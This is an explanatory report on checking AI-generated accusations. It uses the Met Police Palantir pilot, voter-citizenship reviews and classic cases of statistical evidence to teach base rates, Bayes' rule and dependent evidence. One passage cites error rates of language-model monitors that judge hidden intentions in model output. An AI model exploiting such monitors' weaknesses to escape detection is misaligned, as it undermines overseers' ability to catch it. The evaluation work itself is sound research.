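# Checking AI-generated accusations that people cannot verify from the evidence

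## What makes an AI accusation impossible to check by reading the evidence

An AI-generated accusation is a claim by an AI system that a named person, organisation or software agent is responsible for a specified wrong or failure. The AI system is the accuser. The overseer is whoever must decide whether to believe the claim and act on it, such as a court, tax office, employer or police standards department. Many such accusations rest on linked records, which are records from different sources that someone has joined because they seem to concern the same person or thing. Once the accuser has gone through millions of these, no overseer can repeat the work or check the accusation in the ordinary way, by reading the evidence for it.

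### The Metropolitan Police and Palantir

In October 2025, for example, after a BBC documentary about misconduct in its ranks, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) brought in the American software company Palantir to combine its staff data in one system. According to Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot*, which examines the force's data protection assessment, the project covered more than 50,000 current employees and about 90 data sources, including sickness records, overtime, expenses, building access and public complaints.

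In April 2026 the Metropolitan Police spent a week acting on what the system had found, and published the results. Police arrested two officers, and the force suspended two more and put them under investigation for gross misconduct. It was assessing 98 officers for abusing the computer system that rosters shifts, and had given about 500 others prevention notices, which are warnings that stop short of a misconduct assessment. Another 42 senior leaders faced assessment for spending too little time in the office, and 12 officers were under investigation for failing to declare that they were Freemasons. A further 30 received notices for what the force called "suspected but uncorroborated" Freemasonry.

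If no officer appears in two of these groups, 156 people were arrested, suspended, under investigation or under assessment, and about 530 were warned. Press accounts did not make this difference clear. Feldman wrote in *Met could expand Palantir AI use after 'hundreds' identified* that hundreds of "rogue police officers are now facing the sack", although most people in the Met's count had only been warned.

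At least one of the week's discoveries led to a dismissal. In October 2026 the force fired the head of its volunteer officers, who had used a work phone to copy intimate images of a woman, according to Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe*.

It is not known how often the accusations were wrong. Neither the April announcement nor the reports of the October dismissal say how many officers were cleared. In June, Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026) mentioned "a number of cases" in progress but gave no outcomes. The nearest figure to a total comes from the force's deputy commissioner. In *Unified Operational Analytics Procurement*, a letter to London's deputy mayor for policing, Jukes (2026) reported 7,000 anomalies "which may indicate error or manipulation". The letter does not separate clerical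 errors from manipulation, so the total does not show how many of the anomalies may be offences.

Testing does not make up for this either. The official responsible for the pilot acknowledged in November 2025 that "full testing has not been completed in the usual manner", but was satisfied with testing on the live system instead. Computer Weekly found that, according to the data protection assessment, the force had not planned performance tests, though that phrase may refer to speed and load rather than accuracy. The pilot was still running in December 2026, when the campaign group Liberty told the London Assembly that freedom of information requests were not yielding enough information about how police use AI (Jaffer, 2026, *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*).

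### Why reading does not work

Suppose an accuser has searched ten million records. An overseer who spent one minute on each would need about 167,000 hours to read them all, or roughly 93 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

Jukes gave an example from intelligence work in which searching for about 50 named people across 50 reports can take ten people eight hours, or more than an hour and a half per report. With the proposed software, one person would need one hour, or just over a minute per report. That person would start from the results of an automated search, already rated red, amber or green for risk. The other 79 hours are saved because nobody does the search by hand, so the person has time to check the items ranked highest but hardly any to check whether the ranking is right.

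Hiring 93 readers for a year would not solve the problem either, because each would see only about 1% of the records, and accusations of this kind often depend on combinations of records. The Met's own example is an officer who hardly attends the workplace and has also declared a second job. Neither fact means much alone, so someone has to see both. Ten million records form about 50 trillion pairs, too many for human readers to check however they divide the work.

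People can check some AI accusations by reading the evidence. In the case of the volunteer chief, investigators needed software to find the conduct, but the evidence was a few images and messages on a phone, which a misconduct hearing could look at. Reading the evidence is not enough to check an accusation based on a pattern of shift entries. A single odd entry proves little, and the case against the officer depends on how the entries compare with everyone else's over many months. An overseer can read that officer's whole file carefully and still not know how many blameless officers have a file just like it.

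### Three questions that an accusation runs together

An overseer who is told "the system has identified misconduct" has to check at least three claims: that the records are true, that they concern the accused, and that guilt follows from them. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

A roster entry may be false because a supervisor typed the wrong date. This is a failure of the first kind, and an unknown share of the 7,000 anomalies may be mistakes like this.

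The second kind is easier to miss. Building-access data show where a pass went, and location data show where a phone went. The Metropolitan Police Federation's *MPF Statement on Use of AI to monitor Police Officers* objected that the force could use location data to question overtime claims or sickness absence "without proper factfinding or context". It also advised officers to be extremely cautious about carrying work phones off duty. Officers who follow that advice will leave their phones behind more often, so a phone's location will be a less reliable guide to where the officer is.

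Even accurate records about the right person may not show guilt. The Police Federation, which represents rank-and-file officers, called the Met's approach "automated suspicion" and warned that such tools could misread "unsustainable workload pressures, sickness or overtime as indicators of wrongdoing", as quoted in Police Professional's *MPS confirms the use of AI to spot potential misconduct*. The Federation has an interest in the matter, but its logical point holds regardless, because an officer on a short-staffed team and an officer who pads claims can both produce a long run of overtime.

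Formal misconduct hearings already keep these steps apart. The Metropolitan Police published a panel's findings in one roster case, which has no known connection to the pilot. In separate stages, the panel asked which facts the officer admitted, which further facts the force had proved on the balance of probabilities, whether those facts breached professional standards, and whether the breach was serious enough to justify dismissal. The last two questions require judgement, so even complete and accurate roster data cannot settle them.

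### The quantities an overseer needs

An overseer cannot tell from reading the evidence how many innocent people look guilty in the data, so the overseer has to reason with probabilities. Suppose a police force has 10,000 officers, of whom 100 abuse the roster. A certain pattern of shift entries appears in the files of half the guilty officers and 1% of the innocent ones. If an accuser names everyone whose file has the pattern, it names 149 officers, of whom 50 are guilty and 99 are innocent.

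| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common guilt is in the population searched, before anyone considers the evidence in the case | 100 in 10,000, or 1% |
| Likelihood ratio | How many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent | 50% ÷ 1% = 50 |
| Posterior probability | The probability of guilt after combining the base rate and the evidence | 50 in 149, about 34% |
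| False positive rate | The share of innocent people whom the accuser names | 99 in 9,900, or 1% |
| Precision | The share of the accuser's accusations that are correct | 50 in 149, about 34% |

Bayes' rule connects the first three. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of guilt divided by the probability of innocence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The base rate of one guilty officer for every 99 innocent ones gives prior odds of guilt of 1 to 99. The evidence is 50 times more probable if the officer is guilty than if the officer is innocent, so the posterior odds are 50 to 99. That makes the probability of guilt 50 ÷ (50 + 99), or about 34%, so the accused officer is still more likely innocent than guilty.

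The posterior probability and the precision are equal here only because every accusation rests on the same pattern. If an accuser uses different evidence against different people, its precision is an average over all its accusations, while the posterior probability varies from person to person.

People confuse the false positive rate with precision more than any other pair, and the Met's figures show how far apart the two can be. Take the roughly 690 people whom the force arrested, investigated, assessed or warned, out of more than 50,000. Suppose that the dismissed volunteer chief was the only guilty one. The false positive rate would still be below 1.4%, which sounds excellent, and precision would be close to zero. Now suppose that all 690 were guilty: the false positive rate is zero and precision is 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published numbers are compatible with anything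 between them. (Strictly, these would be error rates for the software and the Met's staff together, since the force says that automation supports professional judgement and does not replace it.)

### Why the accuser's own confidence does not help

An AI accuser may attach a figure to its accusation, such as "99% confident". Until someone has tested that figure, it is only another output of the system under examination, and it could mean several things other than the posterior probability that the accusation is true.

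In the invented police force, for instance, a designer might get 99% from the fact that 99% of innocent officers do not show the pattern. That figure is correct for innocent officers, but the probability that an officer with the pattern is guilty is still 34%. In another system, the figure might measure how closely two names match, or a language model might have produced it because such reports usually contain one.

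A track record gives a stated confidence its meaning. If an overseer collects many accusations made with 90% confidence, checks each by other means, and finds that about nine in ten were correct, then the figure works as a posterior probability, but only for cases of that sort. If the designers had tested the roster pattern on a set of officers of whom half were guilty, the prior odds would have been 1 to 1, the posterior odds would have been 50 to 1, and the accuser would have been right 98% of the time. In the real workforce, where guilt is rarer, the same pattern with the same likelihood ratio is right 34% of the time.

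### The cost of refusing

An overseer could avoid all these errors by rejecting every accusation that nobody can check by reading the evidence. In the example, this would spare the 99 innocent officers but leave all 100 guilty ones in place.

The Met has missed real misconduct before. Louise Casey's 2022 interim review of its misconduct system found that a fifth of the officers in the system between 2013 and 2022 had been involved in two or more cases, and that the force had dismissed only 1% of those officers, according to City AM's *Met chief vows to ‘confront culture’*. One officer was still serving after 11 cases. The force's response, on the Metropolitan Police website, repeated Casey's conclusion that allegations were more likely to be dismissed than acted upon. Police Professional's *Watched, not led* names Wayne Couzens and David Carrick, two officers notorious for serious crimes,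 among those whose behaviour the force should have identified and stopped much earlier.

This history supports AI searches less than it first appears to. The force already knew about the officer with 11 misconduct cases and kept the officer anyway, and better search does not fix a reluctance to act. Wrongs that produce no complaint are a stronger argument for AI searches. The volunteer chief had copied images designed to disappear after one viewing, then deleted the copies from the work phone. A system that waited for complaints would probably not have found that.

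How much error an overseer can tolerate also depends on the consequences of an accusation. It may be reasonable to ask 149 officers to explain their shift entries in order to find 50 who cheated, but dismissing all 149 would be deeply unjust.

### The order of the checks

An overseer who doesn't automatically accept or reject every accusation needs other ways to test them. These tests work best in roughly this order, because the early ones take little effort and can settle the matter before the later ones are needed.

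1. Work out how rare the offence is and how many people the accuser searched. This requires no access to the evidence.
2. Look for dependence, a relation between items of evidence such that learning one changes how much the next one adds. Two reports copied from a single roster entry should count once.
3. Check that the records are right and concern the right person, a step that officials neglected in one child benefit crackdown, at the expense of families who had done nothing wrong.
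4. Ask for the evidence trail, which is the stored sources and reasoning steps that lead from the records to the accusation. It should be short enough to read and should mark the decisive items, the few records without which the accusation would fail. Cybercheck, a tool sold to American police, became a test of this in court.
5. Draw a sample from the records that nobody has read, knowing what a sample of that size can reveal.
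6. Run the accuser on cases where the answer is already known, and count its errors.
7. Change the evidence and see whether the accusation changes with it. One method puts a stand-in, a person known to be innocent, in the suspect's place.
8. Have a second AI system argue for the accused.
9. Give human reviewers the parts of the case that people judge well.
10. Decide what the remaining probability of guilt permits. A prevention notice can rest on less than an arrest.

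## Starting from how rare the offence is and how many people were searched

Before opening the file, an overseer can write down exactly what the accused is supposed to have done, which people the accuser searched, and how common guilt is among them. It is best to do this first because someone who has already read a persuasive accusation can usually find a population that makes it look stronger.

### The claim and the population

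Small changes in the wording of an accusation can change how many people it is true of. In May 2026 Utah finished checking whether its registered voters were American citizens, and the Lieutenant Governor's Office's *Utah Voter Registration Citizenship Review* (2026) listed 27 confirmed noncitizens. Only 13 of them had ever voted, so an AI that reported "27 illegal voters" would be wrong about 14 people. "27 people who lied about their citizenship" would also be wrong, because 14 of the 27 had ticked "No" beside the citizenship statement and clerks had registered them anyway.

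The population is also easy to get wrong. A federal report in July 2026 counted about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia, but most of them had applied to register and were still "pending" (Groves, 2026, *Most 'noncitizen voters' DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*). Dividing 2,500 by the number of registered voters would therefore give a meaningless rate.

A vague accusation fits more innocent people. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested AI judges that looked for hidden intentions in the output of language models. When the researchers stopped telling the judges which category to look for, Claude Opus 4's false positive rate rose from 15% to 66%, and the share of real cases that OpenAI's o3 missed rose from 22% to 52%. Both models are now old, but any accuser that looks for "anything suspicious" has more ways to match an innocent person. Suppose it tries 1,000 unrelated patterns, each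 of which fits one innocent person in 100,000. About 1% of innocent people will fit at least one pattern. In a population of 2,000,000, that is 20,000 people, compared with 20 for a single pattern. The overseer should therefore ask whether someone specified the pattern before the search or the accuser found it during the search.

### Two calculations

Suppose that one of a bank's 2,000,000 customers made a fraudulent transfer, and investigators know nothing else about who it was. An accuser names a customer whose records fit the fraud. The culprit's records would certainly fit, but so would those of one in every 100,000 innocent customers, or about 20 people. The named customer is therefore one of about 21 who fit, and the probability that they are guilty is about 5%.

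| The evidence fits one innocent person in | Innocent people expected to fit | Posterior probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 million | 2 | 33% |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 83% |
| 1 billion | 0.002 | 99.8% |

These figures assume that the culprit is among the 2,000,000 customers. If there is a 50% chance that the culprit was never a customer, the 83% falls to 71%. Sometimes it is not certain that anyone committed an offence, as in the trials of Sally Clark and Lucia de Berk, discussed in the next section.

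In other searches there may be many culprits. Suppose that 0.1% of the people who claim a benefit are committing fraud, and that an accuser names 90% of the fraudsters and 1% of the honest claimants. Among 100,000 claimants, it names 90 of the 100 fraudsters and 999 of the 99,900 honest people. Its precision is therefore 90 ÷ 1,089, or about 8%.

An accusation is more likely true than false only if the likelihood ratio is larger than the initial odds against guilt. Here the likelihood ratio is 90 and the odds against guilt are 999 to 1, so the accusation is probably false. To reach a posterior probability of 95%, the accuser would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000.

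Catching more fraudsters would hardly improve the accuser's precision, which would rise only to 9% if it caught all 100. If it caught the same number of fraudsters as before but named 0.1% of honest claimants instead of 1%, its precision would be 47%.

The same calculation applies to AI systems that look for invented references in scientific papers. When 2% of references are invented, only about 16% of the flags raised by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best independent checker in *HALLMARK* (2026), are correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models as monitors that flag unethical courses of action, and calculated their precision, the share of flags that are correct, for a case where 8% of the courses of action are unethical. Two of the models would be wrong in more than half of their flags. The others had higher precision but missed over a quarter of the unethical cases.

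In a calculation, evidence can be strong enough to outweigh any sensible base rate. *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* (2024) examined a bridge partnership accused of signalling in a secret code. If cheats would follow the code 90% of the time, the observed play was about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> times more probable for cheats than for honest players. Even if only one partnership in a billion cheated, this ratio would make guilt practically certain. But the paper points out that both the likelihood ratio and the prior odds depend on models and on the numbers chosen as inputs. When the ratio is this large, asking how investigators found the code is more useful than arguing about how common cheating is. If they found it by searching the same hands they used to test it, they had a great many possible codes to choose from.

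### Estimating the base rate

It is tempting to take the accuser's own count as the base rate. In the benefit example, the accuser names 1.089% of claimants, which is about 11 times the true rate of fraud. An overseer who knows the accuser's error rates can correct for this:

true rate = (share named − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

That gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%. Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies it to counts that language models produce. The paper notes that when a violation is rare, the false positive rate matters much more than the detection rate. Even a small error in the false positive rate can therefore change the result a lot. An overseer who believed the rate was 0.9% instead of 1% would put fraud at 0.21%, more than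 double the true rate.

Using a range is therefore safer. If plausible estimates of benefit fraud run from 0.05% to 0.5%, the posterior probability for a named claimant runs from 4% to 31%. Throughout that range, the claimant is more likely innocent than guilty.

### The prosecutor's fallacy and the defence attorney's fallacy

William Thompson and Edward Schumann named two common mistakes about such figures in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (1987). One, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse the probability of the evidence if the accused is innocent with the probability that the accused is innocent given the evidence. In the bank example, a prosecutor might say that because the records would fit only one innocent person in 100,000, the accused has only a one in 100,000 chance of being innocent, when the real probability is about 95%.

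The defence attorney's fallacy is the opposite mistake of dismissing the evidence as worthless because 20 other customers fit it equally well. The evidence has still raised the probability of guilt from one in 2,000,000 to one in 21. If unrelated evidence had already narrowed the suspects to ten people, the same records would make guilt more than 99.9% probable.

Thompson and Schumann tested both mistakes on students. In one experiment, students read about a robbery suspect whose hair matched the robber's, as would the hair of about 2% of people. Some read that an innocent suspect would have a 2% chance of matching, and 22% of this group concluded that the suspect was 98% likely to be guilty, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Others read how many people in the city would match, and only 4% of them made that mistake. In a second experiment, students judged arguments that contained the fallacies,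 and 29% thought the prosecutor's argument was correct, while 69% thought the defence's was.

An overseer can use the first result to check AI reports. If an AI reports that 99% of innocent people do not show a pattern, the overseer should work out how many innocent people in the searched population do show it.

### Base-rate neglect in people and language models

Psychologists call the general tendency base-rate neglect. In the best-known demonstration, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed people short descriptions of professionals and asked how likely each was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group heard that the descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) calculates that the odds of a given description belonging to an engineer should be 5.44 times higher in the first group, but the two groups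 gave nearly the same answers.

Researchers still disagree about how general base-rate neglect is. Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that Koehler contested the claim that everyone neglects base rates in a 1996 review, and that demonstrations usually use problems with low base rates. Accusations from large searches also have low base rates, so this offers an overseer little comfort. Shavit also distinguishes a second mistake, forgetting how common the evidence itself is. Evidence that is common overall will often appear alongside guilt, and can seem to predict guilt when it does not.

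Results for language models are mixed and mostly come from old models. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 neglected base rates about as much as people do. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several generations of models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly. Three of the four large, advanced models tested were mostly rational. But the questions come from famous experiments, so they may have been in the models' training data.

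In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, both before and after learning that one of the two people had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models' answers came close to what Bayes' rule required, about as close as people's answers did.

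But in at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the base rate makes no difference. Claude gave a probability of 100% in all 210 trials when it estimated the frequency of surgery first, but a median probability of 95% when that question came last.

An AI accuser that assumes no innocent person could have a certain piece of evidence against them would make the same mistake, with worse consequences. An overseer can check for this by asking the accuser how many innocent people would have that evidence against them, and should be suspicious if it answers "none". Doing the final multiplication outside the model is also sensible, because anyone can then check it.

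### When the accused comes out of a database search

In the bank example, the accuser found one customer who fitted, and the calculation left out the accuser's findings about everyone else. Statisticians and lawyers have argued for decades about whether this kind of omission matters when police find a suspect by searching a DNA database.

In *People v. Puckett*, a San Francisco jury in 2008 convicted John Puckett of the 1972 murder of Diana Sylvester, a nurse. Police had identified him more than 30 years after the murder by comparing degraded DNA from the scene with about 338,000 profiles in California's offender database. The jury heard that a random person would have about one chance in 1.1 million of matching. It did not hear the defence's figure of about one in three, which was the chance that searching the whole database would produce a coincidental match.

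The defence based its figure on 1996 advice from the US National Research Council. When a suspect comes from a database search, the council recommended multiplying the match probability by the number of people in the database. For Puckett that gives 338,000 ÷ 1.1 million, or about 0.31. This is the number of coincidental matches expected from such a search if the murderer is not in the database. The chance of getting at least one is slightly lower, about 27%.

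The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued in 1996 that this advice gets the direction wrong. A search that finds one match also excludes everyone else in the database, and each exclusion makes the remaining suspects slightly more likely to be guilty. Suppose that 2,000,000 men could have killed Sylvester and that each was equally likely to have done it. If police had tested only Puckett, they could expect about 1.8 of the other men to match too, and the probability that he was the source, based on the DNA alone, would be about 35%. If the search had also excluded 338,000 of the other men, the expected number of other matches would fall to 1.5 and the probability would rise to about 40%. The actual increase would be smaller, because many people in the database were children or not yet born in 1972 and so were never suspects.

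The two sides are answering different questions. The Council's figure shows how often a search like this would produce a match by coincidence, which matters to someone deciding whether to run such searches. A jury needs to know how likely it is that the man who matched left the DNA, which is what Balding and Donnelly calculate. The figure the jury heard, one in 1.1 million, is not enough by itself to answer either question. Even the 40% leaves out the rest of the evidence, such as Puckett's convictions for sexual assault.

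Both approaches lead to the same answer if one carries them through. Let *N* be the number of possible culprits, *n* the number of those whom the search covered, and *p* the match probability. The Council's approach asks whether the culprit is anywhere in the database. The likelihood ratio for that is 1 ÷ (*n* × *p*), which is weaker than 1 ÷ *p*, but the prior odds are *n* ÷ (*N* − *n*), which are much better than the odds for any one person. Multiplying them gives

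posterior odds = 1 ÷ ((*N* − *n*) × *p*)

and these are also Balding and Donnelly's odds against the man who matched. The mistake is to weaken the evidence because of the search while keeping the low prior odds of a single suspect.

An overseer should be careful about applying this argument to AI searches. It works for DNA because a test excludes nearly everyone who does not match. In the police example of the previous section, however, only half of the guilty officers show the roster pattern, so an officer without it is still about half as likely to be guilty as before. If an AI system checks everyone and finds only one person, that is strong evidence only if the system would have found the others had they been guilty.

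### Utah's search for noncitizen voters

Utah's citizenship review is an example of searching a large population for something that almost nobody in it has. The review used SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a federal system that matches records from several agencies. The government originally used SAVE mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 it added Social Security data and opened the system to mass searches of voter rolls, as Putterman (2026) explains in *Is the federal SAVE tool booting naturalized citizens from voter rolls?*. The same arithmetic applies to AI investigators, although SAVE is not one.

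State officials first compared about two million voters with driving licence records. According to Utah Policy's *Citizen Review Update*, which reproduces the state's announcement of January 2026, this left 71,314 people whose citizenship was unclear. SAVE confirmed most of them as citizens and left 8,836. Officials then concentrated on active voters born outside the United States. There were 2,119 of these, and 77% turned out to be citizens, Deseret News (2026) reported. That left 486 people, to whom the state sent letters. At that point it had confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted. (It had found four others before the review began and did not count them.)

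Many accounts stop there, but the review went on to inactive voters and to people with incomplete records. The Utah Lieutenant Governor's Office published these final figures in May:

| Stage of the review | Records |
|---|---|
| Checked in total | 2,069,640 |
| Not confirmed by driving licence data | 73,811 |
| Sent to SAVE | 71,256 |
| Not confirmed by SAVE | 8,917 |
| Left for manual review, including records SAVE could not take | 10,718 |
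| Found to be citizens in that review | 5,659 |
| Still unconfirmed | 5,007 |
| Likely noncitizens | 25 |
| Confirmed noncitizens | 27 |

The review confirmed about one noncitizen per 77,000 registered voters. If all the likely and unconfirmed cases were also noncitizens, the rate would be 0.24%, nearly 200 times higher. That is implausible, since 2,936 of the 5,007 unconfirmed voters gave a birthplace in the United States and about 2,000 had old records that lacked the necessary numbers. Still, the review does not establish an exact base rate.

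"Not confirmed" would work badly as an accusation. Of the 10,718 people in the manual review, only 52 (about 0.5%) were confirmed or likely noncitizens, and more than half were certainly citizens. The office concluded that both databases were reliable for confirming citizenship but not for showing that someone lacked it. When citizens outnumber noncitizens by tens of thousands to one, a few citizens with missing or outdated records are enough to outnumber the real cases.

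Deidre Henderson, the Republican lieutenant governor who ran the review, had herself been marked as a noncitizen by a county clerk in 2022, while she was the state's chief election officer. The clerk did so because Henderson was born overseas, in the Netherlands, where her father was serving with the US Air Force.

Texas had better results from SAVE, but still many errors. The Texas Secretary of State ran more than 18 million voters through the system and identified 2,724 potential noncitizens. Further checks showed that 578 of them were citizens, according to the state's press release of September 2026, quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). SAVE wrongly flagged only 0.003% of all voters, a very low false positive rate, but at least 21% of its flags were wrong, so each side of the political argument can cite a figure in its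 favour. In December, News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reported a similar figure of 22% from a study of the system.

Raw Story also quotes a journalist as saying that Texas referred just 117 people to the attorney general. That number does not measure precision, because the state had said it would refer noncitizens who had voted, and a noncitizen can be on the voter roll without voting.

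Official accuracy figures can make false flags seem more common than they are. The Washington Times (2026) reported that SAVE's accuracy had fallen from 99% to 98%. The 98% refers to manual checks that staff carry out after the system fails to confirm someone's citizenship, not to all 60 million voters SAVE had processed. Wrongly flagging 2% of those voters would have produced 1.2 million false flags, but by March SAVE had flagged only about 25,000 people in all.

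When an offence is this rare, a tiny error rate can produce an entire finding. In August 2026 President Trump cited a Census Bureau report as proof that more than 24,000 noncitizens had voted in 2020, out of more than 128 million voter records. NPR's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026) reports that data and election experts questioned its methods. An analysis that wrongly labelled one in every 5,300 citizens as a noncitizen would report about 24,000 noncitizen voters even if there were none. The count may still be correct, but relying on it requires evidence that the error rate is well below one in 5,300.

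### Choosing between several populations

An accused person belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem.

In the invented police force, where 100 of 10,000 officers abuse the roster, an officer with the roster pattern has a 34% probability of being guilty. If 2,000 of the officers are supervisors who can edit the roster, and 80 of the 100 abusers are among them, the probability is 68% for a supervisor with the pattern and 11% for anyone else with it. The 34% is correct as an average across both groups, but it is too low for supervisors and too high for everyone else.

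Using the narrower population gives a better estimate only if the overseer also knows the false positive rate within it. Supervisors correct other people's entries, so innocent supervisors may show odd patterns more often. If 4% of innocent supervisors have the pattern instead of 1%, the probability for a supervisor drops from 68% back to 34%.

Missouri may have picked out a group in which both noncitizens and false flags were more common. The state used SAVE to check only about 6,000 voters whom officials had some reason to suspect, which should have raised the base rate. Yet in St. Louis County the number of flagged voters fell from 691 to 133 after corrections, according to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. SAVE made most of its mistakes about people born abroad, particularly those who became citizens later, and the suspected voters may have been largely people of this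 kind.

A court faced the reference-class problem in *United States v. Shonubi*. Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian who worked as a toll collector near New York, was caught at Kennedy Airport in 1991 with 427 grams of heroin in his body. His sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips, but there was no direct evidence of those amounts. Prosecutors estimated the total from the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport. An appeals court rejected the estimate because it wanted evidence specific to Shonubi. The philosophers Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson later asked why anyone should compare him with Nigerian smugglers rather than, for example, toll collectors, who on average smuggle no heroin.

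Nobody has found a general rule for choosing the right population for estimating the base rate. In practice, an overseer can choose the narrowest population with decent figures on both guilt and false positives, but must then avoid counting the same fact twice. For example, if the base rate is already higher because the accused officer is a supervisor, the overseer cannot also count being a supervisor as evidence against the officer.

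Law and fairness may rule out using some populations, such as those defined by ethnicity or sex, even when they are statistically informative. People feel strongly about this, and some AI models give similar responses. Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned a person who judged a man more likely than a woman to be the doctor, although the models had used the same reasoning. An AI reviewer may therefore object to a calculation because of the group it mentions, and the overseer has to work out whether the objection is about fairness or arithmetic.

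When more than one population is a reasonable choice, the overseer should calculate the probability of guilt using each one. If a supervisor's probability is 34% with one population and 68% with another, the overseer needs more evidence for the accusation and should not just choose the population that gives the higher probability.

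## Counting evidence once when items depend on each other

An accuser that has gone through millions of records can usually list ten or twenty things that count against a person. Each may prove little by itself, like the roster pattern in the invented police force. The strength of the list depends on how much each item adds to the others, so a long list can look overwhelming even when it is weak evidence.

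### How to combine several items

The likelihood ratios of two items combine like this:

joint likelihood ratio = ratio of the first item × ratio of the second item given the first

The second item needs a ratio measured only among people who show the first item. This ratio is how many times more common the second item is among the guilty people in that group than among the innocent ones. A third item needs a ratio measured among people who show the first two, and so on. Multiplying the items' separate ratios is valid only if the items are independent among guilty people and also independent among innocent people.

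Suppose an accuser lists ten items against an officer in the invented force, where 1% of officers abuse the roster, and each item alone has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the items are independent in both groups, the joint ratio is 4<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,050,000, and the officer is almost certainly guilty. If the ten items repeat three underlying records, each of the seven repeats has a ratio of 1, so the joint ratio is 4<sup>3</sup>, or 64, and the probability of guilt is 39%. The list could look the same in both cases, and every item could be true.

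Most dependence is less complete than copying. Take two signs, odd roster entries and long overtime, and suppose that each appears in the files of 40% of guilty officers and 10% of innocent ones. Each sign alone has a ratio of 4, but the value of the pair varies a lot:

| Situation | Guilty officers with both signs | Innocent officers with both signs | Joint likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signs are independent in both groups | 16% | 1% | 16 |
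| Understaffing causes both signs in innocent officers | 16% | 3.6% | 4.5 |
| One method of cheating causes both signs in guilty officers | 40% | 1% | 40 |
| The second sign is a copy of the first | 40% | 10% | 4 |

It would also be a mistake to treat all related items as duplicates. When one method of cheating leaves two traces that innocent people rarely show together, the pair is stronger evidence than the separate likelihood ratios suggest.

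Where guilt is rare, nearly everyone in the records is innocent, so an overseer can often estimate how often two signs occur together among innocent people by counting. If the signs were independent, about 11% of all officers with odd entries would also have long overtime, compared with about 36% if understaffing caused both. The same check is harder for guilty people because there may be only a handful of proven cases.

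### *People v. Collins*

In June 1964 someone pushed a woman to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins, who roughly matched the descriptions. The victim could not identify Janet, and the other main witness had been unsure about Malcolm at a police line-up.

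At the trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain that one can multiply the probabilities of independent events. The prosecutor then supplied six frequencies himself:

| Characteristic | Assumed frequency |
|---|---|
| Yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
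| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |
| All six multiplied together | 1 in 12 million |

In *People v. Collins* (1968), the Supreme Court of California overturned Malcolm's conviction. The court found no evidence for any of the six frequencies and no proof that they were independent. For example, most men with beards also have moustaches. If all of them do, the moustache adds no information and the result is 1 in 3 million. The couple's race also enters the calculation more than once.

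In an appendix, the court accepted the figure of 1 in 12 million for the sake of argument and asked how likely it was that a second such couple existed, given that the witnesses had seen one. The probability is about 41% if 12 million couples could have been in the area, and 12% if only 3 million could have been. The court said only that the number was more than "several million". If the moustache adds no information, the probability rises to about 93% with 12 million couples and 42% with 3 million.

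### Sally Clark

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that an affluent, non-smoking family like hers had a 1 in 8,543 chance of losing a baby to cot death, the sudden, unexplained death of an infant. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths.

Squaring the figure assumes that a family that has lost one baby to cot death runs no higher risk than any similar family. The Royal Statistical Society objected that unknown genetic or environmental factors may make some families prone to cot death. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated from English statistics that a first cot death makes a second five to ten times more likely. That correction alone changes 1 in 73 million to between 1 in 15 million and 1 in 7 million.

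This is still a very small number, and reading it as the probability that Clark was innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The jury also needed to know how often a parent murders two babies. Hill estimated that double cot deaths are 4.5 to 9 times as common as double murders. If those were the only two possibilities, Clark would have been 82% to 90% likely to be innocent before anyone considered the medical evidence.

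Hill also criticised Meadow's choice of characteristics. Cot death is less likely in affluent, non-smoking families, but these families also commit fewer murders, so the same facts should have lowered the probability of both. Meadow also left out that both babies were boys, which makes cot death more likely.

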